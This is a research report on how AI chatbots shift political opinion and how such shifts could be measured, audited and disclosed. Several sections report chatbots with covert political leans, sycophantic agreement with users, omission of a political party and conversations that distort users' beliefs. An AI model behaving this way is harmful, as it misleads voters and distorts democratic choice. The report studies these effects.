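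Reaching enough people is a larger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached.

Newer models are more persuasive. The 2025 experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven later models outperformed the advertisements in tests on 19,145 people. Greater persuasiveness would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not make people more willing to start a conversation. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, worked on the cost and benchmark studies and the eight-week experiment, so the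 research teams overlap.

The figure of $48 per persuaded voter also reflects American prices. Advertising costs less and survey payments are lower in many countries, and a campaign in Brazil or India could use messaging apps that voters already use. The cost per persuaded voter there could be much lower.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a campaign gets 10% of a country's people to have an openly persuasive conversation about a policy. Support among them rises by 21 percentage points, a third of the increase lasts, and every conversation pushes the same way. National support then rises by:

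0.10 × 21 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.7 percentage points

Now suppose that nobody runs a campaign, but 30% of people regularly use a chatbot with a steady covert lean worth 1 point. Persistence is 1 because the exposure continues:

0.30 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 percentage points

One third is a reasonable estimate of how much of the effect remains after about a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the large British study, found that 36% to 42% remained, and Lin and colleagues found a similar figure. The other assumptions in the first case are generous, and the table changes them one at a time.

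| Change to the first case | National shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| The campaign reaches 0.9% of people, as the $1 advertisement did | 0.06 |
| Only 14% of the effect remains, as in Britain after five to ten months | 0.3 |
| Conversations push 60% of people one way and 40% the other | 0.14 |
| The shift is 6 points, about the average for Canadian candidates | 0.2 |

In the second case, 30% is close to the share of people in richer countries who use generative AI. Narrowing this to the share who discuss the policy would be wrong, because the 1-point figure seems to include people who never mentioned it.

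But the covert chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view, so everyone who heard its arguments could change sides. A chatbot that always leans the same way also talks to people who already agree with it. If half its users already agree and don't change their minds, the national shift falls from 0.3 to 0.15 points. The first case needs the same correction if the chatbot in the open conversations also argued against people's existing views.

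These small totals help explain why the persuasion measured in experiments has had so little visible effect on politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a technology that persuades better than experts, its effects should be visible, and finds no evidence that they are. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that turning this ability into real influence may be difficult. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against national shifts of many points, but much weaker evidence against shifts of half a point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the polls.

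### Chatbots that move towards the user's view

Directional agreement may be low because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is using them, which is called sycophancy. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2025) measured how far each side moved in debates between American adults and GPT-4o. The chatbot began by opposing the participant's view. Some participants debated a standard chatbot, and others debated one that knew their background and opinions. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

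| Group | Change in people's opinions | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot changed their opinions only slightly more than those who read a statement. The person's and the chatbot's positions moved closer together in 133 of 166 debates, and in 89 of those the chatbot's position shifted more than the person's. The chatbot also shifted further when it had more information about the user, which suggests that personalisation could make chatbots less likely to push different users' opinions in the same direction.

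The experiment probably overstates this tendency. Researchers had told the chatbot to take a position, and it may have shifted partly because it was returning to its usual view. A chatbot that starts with its usual view might hold to it more firmly.

Sycophancy may also vary by language. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) gave three models 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism in six languages. The table shows how often each model agreed.

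| Language | GPT-4o mini (%) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Spanish | 25 | 4 | 35 |
| French | 18 | 12 | 43 |
| Chinese | 18 | 8 | 43 |
| English | 18 | 3 | 11 |
| Portuguese | 10 | 6 | 2 |

All three models agreed more often in Arabic than in English, but GPT and Gemini agreed less often in Portuguese than in English.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of sycophancy here. The prompts attributed each opinion to "one of my friends", so the model was not necessarily agreeing with the user. It may also have expressed different values in different languages. To distinguish sycophancy from differing values, researchers would need to present opposite opinions on the same question and count how often a model agrees with both. In Arabic, GPT disagreed with none of the 353 opinions, which suggests some reluctance to contradict people.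 The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Chatbots that push opinion in opposite directions do not always cancel each other out. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the chatbot assigned to the "not far enough" side shifted opinions 0.96 points on the study's scale, while the one assigned to the "too far" side shifted them 0.38 points in the other direction. If half the population talked to each chatbot, the average opinion would move 0.29 points towards "not far enough".

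Sycophancy also does little to offset some kinds of influence. If a chatbot leaves a party out of its answers, as ChatGPT did with Tisza in Hungary, users of all political views may overlook that party. A false claim about a voting procedure could mislead them all in the same way. Omissions and factual errors probably push users in the same direction more often than answers about opinions the users have already expressed.

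### Reasons the total could be larger

The covert experiment lasted eight weeks, but people may use chatbots for decades. Suppose that every eight weeks of use adds 1 point to the shift among users, and that a third of the accumulated shift survives the next eight weeks. The total would level off:

1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 points

With 30% of people exposed, the national shift would be 0.45 points instead of 0.3. If none of the effect faded, the shift would reach 6.5 points among users after a year and almost 2 points nationally. Nobody has measured which pattern is more accurate. The Italian participants' convictions changed little over four weeks, which is some evidence against a rapid build-up, but four short conversations are a poor test of daily use.

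Young people could also be more affected. In the Dutch survey, those aged 18 to 34 were almost three times as likely as those aged 55 and over to say they would probably ask AI for political advice. A small shift in the national average could therefore reflect a larger shift among young adults. They also have more years of voting ahead of them, and each person may shift more if young people's opinions are less settled.

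The formula also covers only one topic, but a chatbot discusses many. A lean that moves average support for one tax by 0.3 points hardly matters. If the same lean also moves average opinion by 0.3 points on each of dozens of other subjects, such as housing, energy and immigration, more people will change their minds about something that affects their vote. An experiment on a single policy cannot detect this combined effect.

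Small shifts can decide close elections. Lula won Brazil's 2022 run-off by 1.8 percentage points, and Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 run-off by about the same margin. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.7 points would have changed it by 1.4, too little to reverse either result. A shift of one point would have reversed both. The shift would also have to be in votes rather than only in opinions, and experiments usually find smaller effects on the choice of candidate than on views about a single policy. Rival campaigns could use chatbots to persuade voters in opposite directions, which would lower directional agreement but not necessarily offset a lean in the chatbots that voters already use.

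## How a shift across a population could be detected

If chatbots change a country's average opinion by less than a point, as the rough estimates suggest, ordinary polls will not detect it. Researchers would need much larger samples and a way to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changes people's minds.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups' answers on a 0-to-100 scale, and the answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is:

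2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. For a difference of 1 point:

2 × 7.84 × 25² ÷ 1² = 9,800

Surveying the same people beforehand reduces this number, because most of the differences between people already exist before the study. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the earlier ones account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation:

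9,800 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 3,500

| Difference to detect (points) | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 390 | 140 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.3 | 109,000 | 39,000 |

On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the single-survey figures are four times as large.

An ordinary national poll has about 1,000 respondents. Two such polls of different people would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is larger, with 2,537 to 10,916 respondents in the three waves that *Anamnesis* (2026) lists. If researchers split 10,000 people into two equal groups and surveyed everyone twice, they could detect a difference of about 0.8 points between the groups.

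Most experiments on chatbots are designed to detect bigger effects. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a planned sample of 400 people per group, chosen to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points on this scale. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.85 points.

A large sample does not correct an unfair comparison. If chatbot users' opinions were already changing faster than other people's, a survey of 39,000 people per group would only measure that difference more precisely.

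### Repeated output audits

If researchers repeat an output audit often, they can see when a chatbot's answers changed and in which languages. They then know when and where to look for a change in opinion.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and 22 variations of each, some of which added a statement such as "I am a Democrat". Some questions had answers that depended on events, while others had answers that should have stayed the same throughout the campaign. If an answer that should have stayed the same changed, the cause was probably the model and not the news.

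The chatbots' answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts matched updates the companies had announced, but others had no known explanation, so researchers cannot rely on announcements to learn when a model has changed. They also need to collect answers while each version is available, because they may be unable to query it after the company replaces it.

Auditing several languages is harder because a difference between languages may only reflect variation between runs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues put each statement to a model in a separate conversation and repeated the whole questionnaire four times in each language so they could compare the two. The difference between languages varied from run to run with a standard deviation of up to 1.09 points on the Political Compass scale. GPT-3.5's shift of 4.8 points between English and French is far larger than that, but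 a shift of 1 point might be chance.

They also checked the Spanish translation for changes in meaning before looking at any answers. They flagged ten of the 62 statements, but leaving these out did not reverse any of the clear differences between Spanish and English. Switching to a second questionnaire made more difference, because GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish did not appear there. An audit should therefore use more than one set of questions, and native speakers should write some of them from scratch, because translated questions may miss the issues people in the country argue about.

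An audit in one language can also rank chatbots wrongly for speakers of another. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the five models in pairs, four or five of the ten pairs changed order between English and Spanish or French, though some of those models were almost tied. Users are unlikely to notice such differences because they rarely see what the same chatbot says in another language.

Scoring is another source of error. Monthly audits produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model score them. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that these models score the same material inconsistently across languages, especially languages with little available text, and that larger models are no more consistent. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), four scoring models ranked nine ways of wording their instructions.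 When the models scored translations, their rankings correlated at 0.46 for languages with plenty of text and 0.04 for languages with little.

These errors can look like a language effect. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers are slanted in both English and Bengali. The scorer wrongly flags 10% of neutral answers in each language, but it catches 90% of slanted answers in English and only 60% in Bengali:

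English: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 10% = 34%

Bengali: 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%

The audit would report a gap of nine percentage points that does not exist. To correct for this, researchers can have native speakers score a random sample in each language without seeing the model's scores, then estimate how often the model is wrong. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in one test, a model's scores agreed very poorly with people's in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, though both sets ranked the tested systems similarly. Automated scoring may therefore be good enough to rank chatbots but not to judge individual answers.

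### Survey panels and donated chat histories

Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly and ask them to donate their chat histories. They could then see who discussed a topic with a chatbot, what it answered and whether the person's view changed afterwards.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 300 people who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them and answered a survey. This shows that researchers can collect long histories without the company's help. The survey was about how and why participants used chatbots, so it does not show whether their political views changed.

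People who donate their chat logs differ from typical users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, but the most intensive users were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

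Researchers also lose participants at every step. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) started with 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an earlier study. Only 425 agreed to add their records from the survey site Prolific, and 408 of these had usable data. A national panel would shrink in the same way. If 5,000 of its members use a chatbot, 15% of them donate their histories and a tenth of those donors have discussed a given policy, only 75 relevant histories remain. These are enough to describe what people ask, but far too few to detect a one-point shift in opinion.

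Public chat collections are much larger, but their users chose a particular service and agreed to have their chats published. For that reason, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses several of these collections, does not estimate how many people discuss politics with AI.

Chatbots can also contaminate the surveys themselves. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the 712,930 survey and study submissions they examined. About 55% of these assisted submissions contained ChatGPT's answer to a question about the participant's own attitudes, preferences or similar matters. If those answers differed from the participants' real views by 30 points on average, the survey average would be wrong by about 0.17 points:

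0.01 × 0.55 × 30 ≈ 0.17

That is more than half of a 0.3-point shift. The true error is probably smaller, since people often used ChatGPT for only part of a submission, and the figures come from weekly ChatGPT users in Britain, the United States and Canada. Still, researchers using surveys to detect very small effects need to check for this error.

### Randomised access and encouragement

People who choose to ask a chatbot about politics differ from those who don't, so researchers use random assignment to isolate the chatbot's effect. Before California's referendums in November 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave voters either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they voted.

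This does not rule out a small effect on opinion. The trial's registration, *BallotBot*, lists a planned sample of 2,400 participants. If half were assigned to each group and all had been surveyed earlier, researchers could reliably detect a shift of about 1.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The comparison also measures only what the chatbot added to an official guide that both groups could consult in some form.

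Researchers can randomly encourage some people to use ChatGPT more, although they cannot stop a control group from using it for months. Paying people works well as encouragement for other media. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports paying participants for correct quiz answers, and mentions earlier studies that used similar incentives to get Americans to watch CNN instead of Fox News and people in China to read foreign news. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) encouraged some people in a representative British sample to use ChatGPT and discouraged others, but measured task performance, not opinions.

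Encouragement requires a much larger sample because many people ignore it, and some would have used the chatbot anyway. Suppose 40% of the control group uses a chatbot, compared with 70% of the encouraged group, and using it shifts opinion by 1 point. The difference between the groups is then only 0.3 points:

(0.70 − 0.40) × 1 = 0.3

An experiment that encourages one group to use a chatbot needs about 39,000 people per group to detect a shift in opinion if it includes an earlier survey. The result applies only to people who would use a chatbot only if encouraged, and they may respond differently from people who already use one every day.

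For regular users, researchers can vary the chatbot instead of access to it, as the eight-week experiment did. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a similar design for social media, randomly changing what participants saw in their feeds and surveying them several times. A chatbot version could give half the participants standard answers and the other half answers that present several sides of an issue. The difference between the groups would show how much the slant of the standard answers matters, and no one would have to give up the chatbot.

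### Bans, outages and model updates

A sudden change in access can serve as a natural experiment. In spring 2023, action by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks, while it stayed available in neighbouring countries. Researchers compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, before and after the ban began. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the Italians' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also finds a large but brief fall in output, and attributes the recovery to users finding ways round the ban.

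*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) suggests that some Italians got round Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day of the ban. If 60% of users got round a ban, a true effect of 1 point would be measured as 0.4 points.

None of these studies measured political opinion. Four weeks without ChatGPT would also not undo views people had already formed, so a study of even a perfectly enforced ban would miss any lasting influence. Outages are even less useful because they usually last only hours.

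Model updates are more useful because they can change the answers millions of people receive without changing who uses the chatbot. If researchers had surveyed the same Brazilian voters before and after Meta AI began to rank candidates, they could have compared changes in opinion among its users with those among users of ChatGPT, whose answers had changed little. The researchers would have had to start the survey before they knew an update was coming.

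### Developers' summaries of their logs

Developers can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that these companies own much of the data on how people use chatbots in everyday life.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) summarises a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It covers the topics people discuss, their ages, and how countries rank by messages per person. Anyone can download and reuse the data, which is published as *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The public summary describes no measure of users' political opinions, and a country's rank does not show how many of its people asked about an election.

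A developer can look for possible influence in users' conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. Because the tool examined one conversation at a time, it usually could not show what a user believed later.

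In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds rose, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users rated the conversations with this potential more positively than usual, so a company that relied on satisfaction scores could miss the problem.

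For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI also linked logs to surveys, matching some users' answers to a short pop-up questionnaire with automated labels for their conversations. The same method could track political opinions before and after a model update, in far more people than a donation study could follow. But users would have to trust OpenAI with their political views, and the public would have to rely on it to report embarrassing results.

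### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

Researchers can trace chatbots' influence through changes in people's language, without a survey or access to chat logs. Early versions of ChatGPT used some English words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more than people did. If people start to use these words more in conversation, they have probably picked them up from ChatGPT or from text it helped to write.

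People may paste a chatbot's words into their writing, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that they have adopted it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore examines unscripted speech, as does *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024). Yakura and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often it would have appeared without ChatGPT, using other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Thirteen to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated.

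Use of "delve" later fell about 15% below the predicted level, after OpenAI released a new free model and people began to treat the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast" and "showcase" remained more common. Researchers tracking only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that the influence was over.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. This test came only three minutes after the game, so the experiment shows how quickly people pick up words but doesn't measure how long they keep using them.

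The evidence for other languages comes from writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model finish sentences from news articles and identified the 20 words it overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

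| Language | Change in the 20 overused words (%) |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +88.9 |
| German | +70.8 |
| Czech | +49.7 |
| English | +25.5 |
| Korean | −22.2 |
| Japanese | −29.9 |
| Persian | −33.2 |

The model overused words for "emphasise" in 24 languages, which suggests that it overuses words with similar meanings across many languages. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the mix of news sites in the collection changed over time and Juzek could not correct for this. Grammar also complicates counting. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that an earlier Korean study counted different forms of the verb "explore" as separate words, which could hide a rise in the verb's overall use.

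These traces show that chatbots can influence many people's language at once, but they are not evidence of a change in opinion, since someone can say "delve" without adopting any of ChatGPT's views.

### Separating chatbots from news and social media

Suppose support for a carbon tax falls by two points in a year. In that year, a television channel changes its editorial line, a social network changes its feed and ChatGPT gets a new model. A survey can measure the fall, but not how much of it each change caused.

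The influence of chatbots also overlaps with that of the news media. Chatbots cite news sites, and journalists write with chatbots, so people who never use a chatbot may still read chatbot wording in a newspaper. Comparing users with non-users would then underestimate the chatbots' total effect. The two groups also differ in age, education and interest in technology, any of which could make their opinions change at different rates.

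As more people use the same few models, non-users become rarer and less typical. Researchers can instead compare groups that receive different answers from the same chatbot. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' scores suggest a missed opportunity. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the economic score hardly changed in English but moved almost six points to the left in French. In Canada, researchers could have compared French and English speakers before and after the change, using topics on which the answers did not change as a further check:

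| Average change in opinion (points) | Topics with new French answers | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| English speakers | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, the estimated effect is half a point:

(2.0 − 1.5) − (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.5

This comparison removes general differences between the two groups and between the two sets of topics. It would still give the wrong result if a Quebec newspaper had campaigned on the same topics at the same time.

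Comparisons between chatbots have a more serious weakness, because they show only how the chatbots differ. If every popular model pushes opinion two points in the same direction, ChatGPT users and Gemini users will not differ. Persuasion researcher Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that one should always ask "Compared to what?" To detect a shared influence, researchers need to compare chatbot users with people who get their information in some other way.

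Yakura and colleagues had two unusual advantages: recordings from before ChatGPT existed, and a period of about 18 months when most users talked to a single model with distinctive patterns in its output. Researchers can no longer collect opinions from before chatbots, but they can repeat questions from old surveys.

### When a change of mind counts as learning

A shift in opinion might be a good thing, because people who learn what a tax would cost them may have good reason to change their minds. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* found in three experiments with young adults that a chatbot improved knowledge of party positions but had weaker effects on which party people preferred. Measuring knowledge alongside opinion helps separate learning from persuasion, but it does not show whether the chatbot chose its facts fairly.

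*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence on opinion is legitimate. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then states its views again. If a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as the poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate.

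They tested this with 4,088 Americans, who discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners, not persuaders. A control group talked to the models about travel. Proposals that had gained support in four earlier deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. The control group's changes showed no such pattern. The models' effects did not clearly differ, even though participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

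Deliberation in the polls had also brought people's views closer together, including by narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The chatbot conversations did not narrow that gap, and participants' views became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than their political opponents would.

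The standard measures the direction of a change but not how it came about. Because false claims can persuade people about as well as true ones, a chatbot could score well while misinforming its users. It could also score badly for giving people an important fact that the briefing material left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences case by case.

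The results do not apply to other countries. All the participants were American, and half of the 12 topics were about how chatbots themselves should behave. The polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Another country would need its own polls on its own disputes, such as the one Denmark has held on the euro. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and may not match other traditions' ideas of good influence. In places without a free press, the government could decide what counts as balanced briefing material.

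*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), from a team led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a standard that is easier to apply abroad. Researchers only need to survey people on different sides of an issue about whether they approve of an answer. However, both sides may approve of an answer that is wrong or says very little.

### A minimal programme for Romania

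Romania has about 19 million people, and its news showed the largest rise in AI-favoured words in Juzek's data. About 6% of Romanians are ethnic Hungarians, most of whom speak Hungarian. They vote in the same elections as Romanian speakers but may get different answers from the same chatbots, since most Hungarian text comes from Hungary. A basic monitoring programme in Romania could have three parts.

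| Part | Size | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly audit | 200 questions, five chatbots, three languages, five repeats | A change in answers |
| Panel, surveyed twice a year | 7,500 Romanian speakers and 1,500 Hungarian speakers | A change of about 0.5 points among Romanian speakers |
| Yearly experiment | 7,000 people in two groups | An effect of about 1 point |

The audit would produce 15,000 answers a month in Romanian, Hungarian and English. Testers should collect them from the apps people use and save every answer. A language model could score them all, and native speakers could check 300 in each language. The organisers could publish half of the questions so that others can repeat the test, and keep the rest secret so that companies cannot tune their chatbots to them. Some changes will look significant by chance because there are so many comparisons, so the organisers should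 act only on changes that appear two months in a row.

The panel's organisers would repeatedly ask the same people about their opinions, their use of chatbots, and the news and social media they follow. Hungarian speakers would need to be overrepresented, because a proportional sample would include only about 540 of them. Even with 1,500 Hungarian speakers, the panel could detect a difference between the two language groups only if their changes in opinion differed by about 1.25 points or more. When the audit finds a lasting change in one language, the organisers could add a survey and compare the groups.

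Researchers would pay half of the experiment's participants to ask a chatbot of their choice about a policy, in their own words, each week for eight weeks. The other half would look up the same policy without a chatbot. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of ordinary chatbot answers against the most likely alternative. The experiment needs participants from outside the panel, because paying panel members to use chatbots would make the panel less representative of the country.

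The organisers should also ask developers how many people discuss politics with their chatbots in each language, since the population estimate depends on that figure. They could leave out vocabulary tracking, which is cheap but does not measure opinion.

The experiment would still be too small to detect an effect of 0.3 points, which would require about 78,000 people. Around 11 countries of any size could reach that number together if each ran the same experiment with 7,000 people. The combined results would show the average effect across those countries, but not whether it was larger in Romania than in Portugal.

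## Disclosure rules and whether labels protect users

A monitoring programme like the one outlined for Romania would take years to produce results, and most users would never read them. A source label, which identifies a chatbot's developer or the country where it was built, costs almost nothing, and people see it just before they read an answer. Several experiments have tested whether labels and similar notices make people harder to persuade.

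### An American and a Chinese label on the same chatbot

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot in April 2026. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, built by an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, built by a Chinese company. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

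After three rounds, participants had moved an average of 10.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 0-to-100 scale, and the label made no significant difference. Before the conversation, the label did lower trust in one respect: people rated the "Chinese" chatbot 0.26 standard deviations lower than the "American" one on honesty and good intentions, but just as high on competence. People then argued with both in much the same way. Only 10 of participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these were split about evenly between the two labels.

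The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The average shift of 10.4 points equals 0.59 standard deviations, and the researchers' main test ruled out differences between the labels of more than 0.28:

10.4 × 0.28 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 4.9 points

A label that made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive would reduce the shift by 2.6 points, which is too small an effect for this test to rule out. The evidence for no difference was also weaker on surveillance, the political topic, than on social media.

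Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, so the remaining participants had all noticed the label. Many users of a real app would overlook it.

### Notices about bias and persuasion

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model argued for the view most academic economists share and was instructed to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

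Without a notice, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter notice and 0.86 after the stronger one. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34% reversed their view without a notice and 22% after the stronger one.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning did not mention parties. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning roughly halved the change in their attitudes. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

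| Notice before the conversation | Participants in the study | Reduction in persuasion (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company built the chatbot | 403 | No significant difference | Not given as a percentage |
| Its training data favours the other party | 2,144 | 23 | 9 to 35 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 2,144 | 28 | 16 to 40 |
| Chatbots can be told to persuade | 3,208 | 48 | 37 to 60 |

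The 48% figure depends on how the results are averaged. The warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks more like a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the size of the shift varied widely between topics. By either calculation, warnings of a few sentences had a noticeable effect, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

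Warnings do not always work. In the experiments on writing assistants, telling people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. People may find it easier to resist something they recognise as an argument than a suggestion that becomes part of their own sentence.

### Why the country label did less

People who saw the bias notices learned that the chatbot was biased and which side it favoured. Those who saw the country label had to infer any bias themselves, and the label flatteringly presented the chatbot as an example of national innovation. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may also feel less hostility towards China than towards the opposing party. Neither of the study's topics set Chinese interests against American ones, so a "Chinese" chatbot arguing about Taiwan might have met more resistance.

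The notices worked at least partly by making people argue. Participants who saw the stronger partisan notice wrote more and pushed back more. But that chatbot was correcting misconceptions, so the notice made them more resistant to accurate information. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning has the same drawback. A good warning would make people more resistant to misleading arguments than to sound ones, but nobody has yet shown that a notice about chatbots does this.

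All 5,755 participants in these studies were in the United States, and the researchers recruited them through paid survey sites. ChatGPT and DeepSeek are both foreign to a Kenyan or a Brazilian, so the label's effect might depend on how people there see the United States and China, or on whether they care where software comes from. Participants also saw the notice only once, immediately before the conversation, and people who see it every day may stop reading it.

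A country label can also point users to the wrong source of bias. A French label on Mistral's chatbot would have been accurate, but it would not have helped users when the chatbot cited Xinhua in Mandarin. An American label on ChatGPT would not show someone in Hanoi that the chatbot had learned about Vietnam's politics partly from state-controlled text. The label on a Japanese chatbot built on Qwen would need to name both Japan and China.

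### ChatGPT as a search engine under EU law

Labels leave users to protect themselves, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to examine their own risks and let outsiders check. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the category had previously contained only Google Search and Bing.

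The designation brings several duties:

- **Risk assessment.** OpenAI must identify "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of the service, including risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must do this every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- **Audit.** Independent auditors must check each year whether OpenAI complies.
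- **Data access.** Researchers whom regulators have vetted can request internal data to study these risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request data that is already publicly accessible.
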